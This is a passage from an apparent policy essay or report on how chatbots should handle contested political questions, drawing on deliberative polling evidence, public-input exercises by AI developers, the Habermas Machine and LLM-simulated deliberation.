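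The researchers reply that equal approval gives a small group more weight than its size would, and that less powerful groups are often small. They add that people disagree about which side has more power, so a developer who tried to correct for the imbalance would be taking sides in another dispute. These are good replies when the weaker group is recognised as one of the sides, but they fail when it isn't, which is another reason to include less common proposals. The objection is strongest against refusing to answer, because the user then gets no argument for change.

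A harder objection is that when a model can identify the better argument, it should say which side has it. Maximum equal approval allows persuasion, and Stray accepts that the winning answer may be very persuasive. But people with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased against them. If a true and important fact lowers approval by 0.10 on one side and raises it by only 0.02 on the other, the rule may select an answer that omits it. The researchers hope that the side helped by the fact would object to its omission, but they call this an empirical question, and their study didn't test it. It would be safer to decide first which facts an accurate answer must contain, and use approval only to choose among answers that contain them.

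A capable model may reason about values better than most of its users, and some people want to hear its conclusion. One participant in the PARETO study praised Grok for immediately stating its answer on gun control. But a model's judgement of which argument is better also comes from its training, and four of the five default models leaned the same way. Until developers can distinguish good judgement from a leaning acquired in training, little is lost if a model withholds its verdict on a contested question, provided it makes the better argument as well as it can. Balance is a mistake when a question isn't contested. In February 2024, for example, a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done society more harm, and it replied that this was for each person to decide.

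## What deliberation does to the distribution of opinion

The proportional and majoritarian standards use opinions people already hold, and maximum equal approval uses their reactions to an answer they have just read. The deliberative standard needs opinions that most people have never had the chance to form. Minipublics provide the best evidence of what those opinions would be. They show that deliberation can shift the average opinion, narrow or widen the spread, produce a new majority, or lead people to see the options as points on a single scale. Any of these changes can happen without the others.

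### How a minipublic works

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organisers have since held more than 150 of them in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. One of the best documented is America in One Room, which Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*

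The research organisation NORC surveyed a random sample of registered voters, who rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). In September 2019, 526 of them came to Dallas for a long weekend. They received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. The organisers assigned them at random to groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained not to reveal any opinion. The groups discussed one policy area at a time, agreed on questions, and then put them to a panel of experts who disagreed with one another.

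Before leaving, 523 participants answered the same survey again in private. Nobody had asked them to vote or reach agreement. A control group of 844 voters also answered the survey twice, without the briefing or discussions.

A citizens' assembly usually has fewer members than a deliberative poll, meets on several weekends and ends with a vote on what the government should do. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members and a chair. Over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women whom the law had affected, talked in small groups, and voted by secret ballot. The votes show the members' final opinions but not how much those opinions had changed, so most of the before-and-after evidence comes from deliberative polls.

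### How far the average moves

In America in One Room, 26 of the 47 proposals sharply divided the parties. On each of these, most Democrats were on one side and most Republicans on the other, and at least 15 percent of each party had chosen the most extreme rating on its side. The table gives average ratings for six of these proposals.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
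|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.3 → 3.3 | 5.7 → 5.4 |

Some of these changes were very large for one weekend. The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 percent, and the share of Democrats who supported the bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. The control group hardly changed. The parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals, and the researchers count the change as significant on 20, compared with the control group's.

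People who had started at 0 or 10 moved inwards, on average, on all 26 proposals. Some of this was inevitable, because a person at the end of a scale can only move one way. But the movement was significantly greater than in the control group, so the scale doesn't explain all of it.

Members of each party also came to dislike the other party less. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

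On many proposals, though, opinion hardly moved. There were 52 party averages, one for each party on each of the 26 proposals, and 16 of them changed by less than a quarter of a point. Neither party moved much on the estate tax, the closest match to the invented question about inheritance. Participants had read in the survey question from the start that the tax applied only to people worth at least $11 million, so they already knew a fact that might otherwise have changed their minds. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that divided them less sharply.

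Summaries of deliberative polls can make stable opinions look rarer than they are. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab lists 38 before-and-after figures from seven polls, and only three changed by five points or less. But these figures are a selection, and readers find large changes more interesting.

Individual opinions can also change much more than the average does. Across 21 deliberative polls, participants' answers moved by an average of 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average answer to a question moved by only 0.09, because many changes cancelled out. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) argues that standard measures of polarization may miss this reorganisation of opinion, and links it to people taking up some well-reasoned arguments and not others.

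### New majorities and less agreement

An average can shift without changing which option wins. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) covers nine deliberative polls on 13 issues, in which participants ranked three to five options. On eight of the issues, the option that beat every other in head-to-head comparisons was different after deliberation.

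Some of the clearest cases come from Texas, where electricity companies used deliberative polls to ask customers how to meet future demand. The table shows participants' first choices in two of these polls, SWEPCO (232 participants) and CPL (216). The percentages exclude people with no recorded first choice.

| First choice | SWEPCO, before and after | CPL, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Build wind or solar plants | 69% → 29% | 68% → 16% |
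| Help customers use less energy | 17% → 51% | 11% → 47% |
| Build fossil fuel plants | 11% → 13% | 11% → 30% |
| Buy electricity from elsewhere | 3% → 7% | 10% → 8% |

In the better-known result from the Texas polls, the share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent across eight polls. That is compatible with the shift toward conservation as a first choice, since people can decide that wind power is worth paying for and also that saving energy should come first. But the two findings show how much the result depends on the question. A majoritarian chatbot that relied on the first-choice question would have recommended wind and solar before the discussions and conservation after them.

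Deliberation didn't usually bring people closer to agreement. List and colleagues measured agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the squares, and this sum rose on only four of the 13 issues. In the SWEPCO poll, the effective number of options, calculated like the effective number of parties, rose from 1.9 to 2.7. A proportional answer based on opinion after deliberation might therefore have to divide its space more evenly than one based on an ordinary survey.

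The largest gain in agreement came in Australia, in a deliberative poll held shortly before the 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Before deliberating, 52 percent of participants wanted a directly elected president, 28 percent wanted to keep the Queen and 21 percent wanted a president appointed by parliament. Afterwards, 64 percent wanted the appointed president, which was the proposal in the referendum.

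### Views that line up on a single scale

People who disagree about the best option may still agree about what they are choosing between. Suppose they discuss coal, gas and wind, and come to see them as points on a scale from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean. Someone who cares most about the environment will then rank wind first, gas second and coal last, and someone who cares most about cost will rank them in the reverse order. Someone in the middle will rank gas first, and nobody will rank it last.

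Preferences like these, in which each person likes options less the further they are from their favourite in either direction, are called single-peaked. They meet Black's condition for ruling out majority cycles.

Real groups rarely meet this condition perfectly, so List and colleagues measured how close they came. They looked for the ordering of the options that fitted the most people and calculated

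S = m/n,

where m is the number of people whose rankings are single-peaked on that ordering and n is the number of participants. If everyone fits, S is 1. With four options and no ties, it cannot fall below one-third, because some ordering will always fit at least that many people.

On average, S rose by 0.10 across the 13 issues. It rose by 0.14 on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should get its electricity, and by 0.12 on the broader goals of energy policy. It did not rise on three prominent issues (the Australian republic, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut). List and colleagues think people had already discussed these enough to settle on a common way of seeing them.

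The largest increase, from 0.52 to 0.80, was on whether towns around New Haven should share their tax revenue. The options had an obvious order, from no sharing to compulsory sharing. Half the participants discussed this issue first, and the other half the airport. In both groups, most or all of the increase came around the time they discussed revenue sharing, which is good evidence that the discussion caused it.

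On the ten issues with enough factual questions to measure knowledge, S rose by 0.15 among participants who knew the most at the end and by 0.05 among the rest. This suggests that learning played a part. But participants might still have copied the rankings of politicians they liked, since knowledgeable people may also be better at following politicians' cues.

Some of the increase in Texas may have occurred simply because more participants had a recorded first choice after deliberating. In the SWEPCO poll, 149 of the 232 participants had one beforehand, and 224 did afterwards. S, the share of all participants whose views fitted the scale, rose from 0.41 to 0.56. Among those with a first choice, however, the share fell slightly, from about 63 to 58 percent. In that poll, deliberation seems to have helped people form a preference more than it helped them agree on a scale. In New Haven, the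 same calculation still shows a large increase on revenue sharing.

### When discussion makes people more extreme

The best-known evidence against deliberation comes from a Colorado study, *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), in which 63 citizens met in small groups to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The groups from Boulder were mostly liberal and those from Colorado Springs mostly conservative. After discussion, the Boulder groups were more liberal on all three issues and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the two cities. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. In *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), Schkade and colleagues report that both changes appeared even in what people wrote anonymously, so participants weren't just saying what their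 group wanted to hear.

This effect is called group polarization, and Sunstein gives two explanations for it. Members of a like-minded group mostly hear arguments for the side they already favour, and they adjust their views to compare well with the people around them.

Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll removes both causes. Random assignment mixes people with different views, the briefing and the panels supply arguments for each side, and nobody has to declare a final view in front of others. The Colorado experiment therefore gives reason to worry about conversations among friends, but it is weak evidence about a well-run minipublic.

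Other experiments support the reply. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, studied a large event on US fiscal policy where the organisers assigned people to groups at random. Participants' views changed with the opinions of others in their group, but not as group polarization predicts. In Finland, Kim Strandberg and colleagues found that like-minded groups became more extreme when they talked freely, but less so with a facilitator and discussion rules. The way a discussion is run seems to matter, as well as who takes part.

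Critics have two further worries about small groups. Members may converge just to get along (homogenization), or they may follow those who are used to being listened to, such as men and people with more education or money (domination). People who run deliberative polls have looked for all three effects in 21 of them, with 372 small groups and 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue:

| Effect | What it means | How often it happened |
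|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | The spread of opinion within the group narrows | 60% |
| Polarization | The group's average moves towards the nearer extreme | 45% |
| Domination | The group's average moves towards its advantaged members' original view | 45% to 48%, depending on the kind of advantage |

If none of these effects existed, each figure would be about 50 percent. Only homogenization was more common than that, and it was weak. The standard deviation within groups fell by an average of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

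These figures are reassuring but not conclusive. Random changes of mind would also produce a near-even split, and groups that moved toward their richer members' views could offset groups that moved away from them. The results also provide little evidence about citizens' assemblies, whose members have to settle on a recommendation and so have more reason to give in to one another.

### Who comes and what they read

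Organisers can invite people at random, but young people, people with less education and people with little interest in the topic are less likely to attend. Paying people, covering their travel and recruiting persistently all help. But a sample with the right mix of ages and incomes may still contain too many people who enjoy talking about politics.

Self-selection could bias the result in either direction. Lindell notes in a review of research on opinion change that people who know less tend to change their minds more. If those people stay at home, a minipublic may underestimate how far the whole public would move. But people who agree to spend a weekend listening to strangers may be unusually open to persuasion. Before America in One Room, participants and the control group gave nearly the same answers when asked whether people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons, which is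 some evidence against this second bias.

Opinion in Dallas became more sympathetic to immigrants and refugees on all five of the sharply divisive immigration proposals. The arguments on that side may have been better, or the briefing materials, the experts or other participants' stories may have presented them more effectively. A before-and-after survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

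Some evidence suggests that the Dallas materials weren't simply slanted to the left. Participants moved to the right on economic questions, and more than 90 percent strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Fishkin and colleagues also cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information hardly changed their views. But a different balanced briefing might still have led to a different result. Organisers could test this by giving two randomly chosen halves of a sample different briefings, each approved by both sides.

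### How long the changes last

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the Dallas participants and the control group again. They combined each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into one score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Ten months after the event, participants' scores had moved much of the way back, and the remaining change was no longer distinguishable from the control group's.

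The researchers reply that this doesn't matter if the aim is to learn what people think right after considering a question properly. Participants later forget the arguments and return to their usual friends and news sources. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the deliberative standard harder to justify to users. A chatbot that follows that standard would give them the view they would hold for a few months after a weekend of study, and perhaps no longer.

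Some other effects did last. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more confident that their opinions were worth listening to. They also became more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although the weekend hadn't covered that.

The most surprising difference was in how participants planned to vote. A year after Dallas, they favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening", but their own analysis explains only a small part of the difference. They estimate that the change in policy views over the weekend made participants about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden, and about 6 points among those slightly left of centre. The 24-point difference between the groups' margins is equivalent to about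 12 points of vote share. The rest may reflect other effects of the weekend or unmeasured differences between the groups.

### What happens to everyone else

Most people never take part in a minipublic, and a referendum shows whether they agree with the people who did.

In Ireland they did. In April 2017, 87 percent of the assembly's members voted against keeping the constitution's near-total ban on abortion unchanged, and 64 percent voted to allow abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In May 2018, 66 percent of voters chose to remove the ban. Many politicians had doubted that voters would accept a liberal law, and the assembly gave them evidence that voters might. But it probably didn't persuade many voters directly, since about three-quarters said in an exit poll that they had always known how they would vote.

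In Canada, two assemblies recommended replacing first-past-the-post elections, and both proposals failed:

| | British Columbia | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly's vote for the new system | 146 to 7 (2004) | 94 to 8 (2007) |
| Support in the referendum | 57.7% (2005) | 36.9% (2007) |
| Support needed | 60% | 60% |

British Columbia's proposal won a majority and failed only because the government had set a higher threshold. In a second vote in 2009, support fell to 39 percent. Ontario's proposal was clearly unpopular from the start, although more than 90 percent of the assembly had backed it.

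The assemblies' members had spent months studying electoral systems, while many voters knew little about the proposals or who had written them. Fred Cutler and colleagues found that British Columbians who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for its proposal. This may be because they trusted a group of ordinary citizens, but people who follow politics closely may also have had other reasons to want reform. The assemblies' near-unanimity may also have come partly from pressure to agree, or from volunteers who already disliked the old system.

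Australia had a similar result. In the deliberative poll, 64 percent of participants made an appointed president their first choice. About two weeks later, 55 percent of voters rejected the proposal. Many who voted against it wanted a directly elected president, the option that participants had largely abandoned.

The public can also learn from a minipublic's work without taking part. In Oregon, a panel of about two dozen citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a one-page statement, which the state sends to every voter. In an experiment before a 2010 vote on longer prison sentences, people who read the panel's statement were much less likely to support the measure than people who didn't. The measure still passed, and many voters had never heard of the panel. Gastil (2018), in *The Lessons and Limitations of Experiments in Democratic Deliberation*, concludes that only a handful of deliberative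 reforms have had a lasting impact.

Fishkin and colleagues want far more people to deliberate. Stanford's online platform uses an automated moderator and has handled up to 1,000 participants at once, in 104 groups. Meta used the platform in 2023 for a deliberative poll about chatbots, where an observer from Democracy Technologies saw some participants leave their cameras off and say nothing.

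## Answering as people would after deliberation

A chatbot that follows the deliberative standard uses the results of minipublics to answer people who never took part in one. James Fishkin argues that these results can be trusted because a good random sample starts with the same opinions as the public, so its later opinions show what the public would think if everyone had balanced information and a proper discussion.

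To apply the standard, a developer has to specify the reference population and what counts as good conditions for deliberation. The developer must also decide whether the chatbot will report the result or adopt it as its own answer. For example, the chatbot could say that a representative sample came to favour keeping the inheritance tax, or it could say that the government should keep the tax.

Suppose that a sample of the invented country's adults deliberates about the tax:

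| View | Survey | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| A: abolish the tax | 54% | 36% |
| B: keep it | 30% | 40% |
| C: raise it | 10% | 8% |
| D: tax heirs instead | 6% | 16% |

The leading view changes from A to B, so a chatbot that adopts the sample's leading view contradicts the current majority. A 500-word proportional answer would give A 180 words instead of 270, and D 80 instead of 30. The total variation distance between the two columns is 0.20, so a sampling chatbot that switched from one column to the other would have to change the view it gives to a fifth of its users.

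Real conflicts between opinion before and after deliberation can be larger. In a 2011 deliberative poll in Japan, support for moving to a pension system of individual investment funds fell from 69 to 29 percent.

### Citing a real minipublic

The easiest method is to cite a minipublic that has already met. If a user asks about Irish abortion law, a chatbot can report how Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted on it in 2017. The user can look up the vote and the evidence the members heard.

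For most questions, there is no deliberative poll to cite. About 150 have been held so far, across more than 50 countries and jurisdictions. Even if each had covered 40 proposals, there would be only about 6,000 results, and many would be out of date.

Results from one country are also a poor guide to opinion in another. Opinion on the US estate tax hardly changed in America in One Room, but that is little evidence of how people would respond in a country where the tax starts at a tenth of the American threshold. A chatbot that cites a minipublic should therefore give the place, the date and the question, as well as the size of the minority.

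### Asking a minipublic about chatbots

A developer can instead convene one minipublic on how the model should behave, and apply its conclusions to many questions. Meta tried this in October 2023 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 others formed a control group. Participants in each country deliberated separately on the same 38 proposals. According to Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI*, they met online in 166 small groups.

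Some of the proposals were about whose perspectives a chatbot should draw on, which is similar to the problem of choosing a reference population. The table shows support for four of them before and after deliberation.

| Chatbots should draw perspectives from | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International organisations, even if local or national views conflict | 70 → 62% | 64 → 63% | 47 → 55% | 52 → 55% |
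| The user's national organisations, whatever their record on human rights | 54 → 44% | 28 → 30% | 34 → 34% | 35 → 39% |
| The user's national organisations, unless their views violate human rights or marginalise groups | 53 → 61% | 58 → 70% | 60 → 68% | 51 → 62% |
| The country that created the chatbot | 72 → 77% | 41 → 51% | 39 → 48% | 45 → 58% |

The clearest result is that, after deliberation, a majority in every country supported using national perspectives if they respected human rights, but no country had a majority for using them without that condition. Chang and colleagues conclude that participants cared less about whether a source was local, national or international than about whether it respected human rights. Deliberation also led majorities of Americans and Germans to favour drawing on the chatbot's country of origin, and a majority of Brazilians to oppose using national organisations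 unconditionally.

But participants judged each proposal separately, so they could approve several that conflict. After deliberating, most German participants wanted chatbots to draw on the views of the user's country, of the country that made the chatbot, and of international organisations, even when these contradict national views. A German who asks an American chatbot about gun ownership could get a different answer under each proposal. None of the forum's topics was how to divide an answer between opposing views, so the results don't favour any of the four standards.

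The participants may also have been unusually interested in the subject. The polling company YouGov first interviewed 16,344 people, and about 9 percent of them took part. It weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but about 60 percent of participants had already used ChatGPT or something similar. In a Pew survey a few months later, only 23 percent of US adults said they had ever used ChatGPT.

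The company that pays for such a forum usually also sets its agenda and decides what to do with the results. Moats and Ganguly (*Bringing AI participation down to scale*, 2025) reviewed a 2023 programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. They found that the projects shared assumptions that the teams rarely stated, and suggested that other forms of participation may have to come from outside the industry.

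### Public input without much deliberation

Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked about 1,000 people how a model should behave, but neither exercise included the briefings and moderated discussions of a deliberative poll.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked a roughly representative sample of Americans to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. Participants could vote on proposed rules or add their own on Polis, an online platform (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). The researchers selected rules based on the votes, then grouped and rewrote them by hand as a constitution, a list of principles for training a model.

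*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) compared a model trained on this public constitution with one trained on the company's own principles. The first model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the matter in positive terms instead of refusing to answer. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

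*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because the principles that most participants chose would govern the model. Choosing principles this way is less troubling than having the model give the majority's view on abortion, since a majority can choose a rule that protects minorities. One of the public's principles, for example, is that the model should give balanced information that reflects all sides of a situation.

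OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from answers instead of rules. People in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI used the disagreements to identify possible changes to the Model Spec, and adopted some but not others.

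The 80 percent figure probably overstates how well the written rules match public opinion. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the rules. Agreement was also weaker in some areas, including political content, which matters most here. Participants judged each answer in isolation, without weighing trade-offs between principles. OpenAI says it would need more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes.

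### The Habermas Machine

An AI system can also help a group of real people find a position they share. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question:

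1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The rule stops very similar drafts from splitting the vote.
5. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
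6. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements. The participants vote again, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The participants never speak to one another. To compare the system with people, the researchers gave 75 groups a human mediator. The mediators weren't professionals, but they had some training and could earn a bonus for a winning statement. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. Participants in other groups preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time.

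Opinions within groups also converged. If 80 percent of a group agree with a proposal and 20 percent disagree, the majority's margin is 60 points. This margin grew by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 percent. The margin didn't grow in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

To see how much the statements reflected minority views, Tessler and colleagues used a program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They placed each opinion and group statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with the proposal, and estimated the weight w in

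statement = w × minority opinion + (1 − w) × majority opinion.

The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, about a quarter more than its size. The researchers attribute this to the first statement appealing to the majority, which prompts criticism from the minority. The extra weight is an error by the proportional standard, but it is easier to defend if the aim is a statement that everyone can accept. The majority still grew more often than the minority, in 29 to 32 percent of discussions that began with disagreement compared with 20 to 26 percent.

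The researchers then held an online assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent. Opinion on Brexit didn't change.

The assembly's results are weak evidence of what an informed public would think, because participants heard no expert testimony. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. If everyone in a group wrongly believes that most families pay the inheritance tax, the machine's statement may repeat the mistake.

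Aiming for agreement is also disputed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. The researchers answer that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because it does so fairly.

The original system used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, and groups of no more than five. Groups this small often leave out uncommon views. If 6 percent of adults want to tax heirs, about 73 percent of five-person groups (0.94⁵) will contain nobody who does. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models can read thousands of opinions at once. But they warn that a statement written to please so many people might have little substance, and that it would be hard to check whether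 the model had invented some of the opinions behind it.

They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 groups of ten, and the machine would write a statement for each group. It would then look for agreement among ten groups at a time, and finally among the ten resulting statements. People could inspect the result at every stage. The researchers say the idea still needs testing, and a view held by 6 percent would have to survive three rounds of compromise.

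### Simulating the deliberation

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the main limit on such systems and explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. A developer could go further and replace the people entirely, by having a model play a few hundred citizens and recording what they conclude. This would produce a verdict on any question within minutes.

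*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* compared this method with a real deliberative poll from 2017, in which South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. For each of six models, the researchers created 498 simulated citizens from the records of real survey respondents, including their age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated for three rounds in groups of six. The table shows what share of those who took a side wanted to resume construction.

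| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59% | 31% to 49% |

In all six simulations, the majority ended on the wrong side. The models were wrong by 10 to 29 percentage points, whereas a developer who ignored deliberation and used the real panel's first survey would have been wrong by about 2.

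The simulated citizens also weren't really deliberating. In earlier tests on other Korean policy questions, between 35 and 50 percent of GPT-6-sol's simulated citizens changed sides during a debate. But when the researchers repeated the debates without letting the citizens see what the others had said, the groups in five of the six models ended in nearly the same place on average. In the Shin-Kori test, the researchers showed each citizen an argument against its position and varied who had supposedly made it. When the argument was labeled as the citizen's own earlier statement, 81 to 93 percent changed sides. In every model, citizens were less likely to change sides if the argument was attributed to another participant than if no source was given.

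Better simulations may be possible, since the models ran with their reasoning switched off, some were small, and the simulated debate was much more limited than the real panel's three-day session. But a developer would have trouble knowing whether a new simulation was accurate. The only direct check is to convene the minipublic it was meant to replace. Tests on past polls give indirect evidence, and newer models may already know the results. All six models knew that the real panel had recommended resuming construction, although that knowledge didn't bring their simulations closer to the panel's result.

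### Lafont's objection

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that even a real, well-run minipublic shouldn't make political decisions without the public's approval. Defenders value minipublics both as a filter, which turns hasty opinions into considered ones, and as a mirror of the people, but Lafont thinks these two claims undermine each other.

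If we should follow a minipublic because its judgement is better, it isn't clear why its members should resemble the public, since a panel of experts, or one that included some foreigners, might judge better still. Following it because its members are like us is also a problem, because deliberation has changed them. They now know more than other people and often disagree with them, so Lafont considers it "a clear case of usurpation" to present their voice as the people's.

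People who weren't there also can't assume that they would have joined the minipublic's majority, because the minority heard the same evidence and reached the opposite conclusion. If 60 percent of a minipublic favour a policy, there is at best a 60 percent chance that a user who knows nothing else would have agreed with them. The chance is presumably much lower for a user who shares the minority's values.

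The objection is weaker against a chatbot than against a minipublic with legal power, because people can ignore a chatbot's answer but must obey a law. A defender can add that ordinary polls are also used to represent people who took no part in them. If a chatbot has to follow some majority, one that has studied the question seems better than one that hasn't. Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman have proposed a more ambitious remedy, a national holiday on which the government would pay everyone to deliberate, but no country has tried it.

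In *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence*, Bächtiger and Goldberg argue for "semi-blind deference", in which some citizens treat a minipublic's recommendation as a trustworthy signal. A chatbot could make that signal more useful by reporting how people with different starting views responded. A Republican who wants fewer refugees learns more from how other Republicans' views changed in Dallas than from the overall average.

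These replies justify an AI reporting a minipublic's conclusion, along with the minority view, to users who may want to take it into account. But they don't justify the AI adopting that conclusion as its own answer, because it would then be telling users who disagree that they are wrong because other people changed their minds.

### Giving the reasons instead of the verdict

Lafont thinks minipublics that disagree with the public can be useful. A minority can cite their conclusions as evidence that its case persuades people who hear it properly, and so reopen a debate that the majority considers closed. In her view, the rest of the public should then examine the arguments, without treating the result as authoritative.

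A chatbot can do much the same in a neutral answer. If a deliberative poll on the inheritance tax had moved opinion towards taxing heirs, the answer could explain what participants learned, which arguments seem to have persuaded them, and why others still wanted to abolish the tax. Users can check a claim about who pays the tax and judge an argument about family farms, but they can't judge a claim that 61 percent of an imaginary panel would agree.

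Simulated deliberation is also more useful for this purpose. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, the simulated citizens nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave over the course of a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. The researchers had no data on real people's arguments for comparison, so a developer would still have to check that these reasons include what people on each side care about.

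Bächtiger and Goldberg doubt that a minipublic's reasons can have much influence in polarised societies, where partisan media drown them out. This is less of a problem for a chatbot, because its users have asked about the subject and can ask follow-up questions.

There is some evidence that talking to a chatbot changes people's views in much the same way as a deliberative poll. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found this across 65 policy questions when it compared 4,088 conversations between people and language models with the results of earlier deliberative polls. But the conversations also spread opinions further apart. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 on questions from America in One Room and by 0.10 on questions from the Meta forum, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original polls. The conversations did not bring the parties closer together either. This may be because each person talked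 to the model alone, while participants in a deliberative poll have to discuss the question with people who disagree with them.

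## Fitting the standard to the request and to the rules in force

A standard that suits one request about a contested question can fail badly on another. A student who wants the arguments about the inheritance tax needs a different answer from a journalist who wants to know how popular the tax is. Developers' choices also depend on written rules from AI companies and governments, and in the United States most of these rules call for some kind of neutrality.

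### Seven requests about contested questions

The table applies the standards to seven requests that a chatbot might receive in the invented country, where 54 percent of adults want to abolish the inheritance tax and 6 percent want to tax heirs instead.

| Request | What suits it | A standard that fails |
|---|---|---|
| "What do people think?" | The survey's percentages, with its date and population | Neutral: equal space hides that abolition has nine times the support of taxing heirs |
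| "What are the arguments?" | The best case for each view, with enough room to explain it | Proportional: taxing heirs gets 30 words out of 500 |
| "What do you think?" | A sentence on why the chatbot isn't taking sides, then the arguments | Majoritarian: the chatbot passes off a poll result as its own judgement |
| "Answer in one word" | "Disputed", or a few words on what most adults want | Proportional, by sampling: neighbours get opposite answers |
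| "Whom should I vote for?" | A comparison of the candidates on the issues the user cares about | Majoritarian: everyone reads that they should vote for the front-runner |
| "Write my speech" | The user's side only | Neutral: a speech that argues for both sides is useless |
| "Simulate a survey" | Many answers, spread as the public's would be | Majoritarian: a thousand simulated people all want abolition |

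The deliberative standard also fails on "What do people think?", because the user is asking about current opinion.

Many users don't make clear which of these they want. "What should the government do about the inheritance tax?" could be a request for arguments, a recommendation or both. A chatbot can cover most of these possibilities by giving the arguments and adding one sentence with the percentages.

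OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) gives two acceptable replies to a user who asks whether the chatbot believes in affirmative action. In one, the chatbot denies having an opinion and offers to present several perspectives. In the other, it calls the topic complex and summarises each side. The denial is doubtful, because many models lean consistently towards one side when researchers make them choose. A chatbot could more accurately say that it prefers not to take sides, as a doctor or librarian might.

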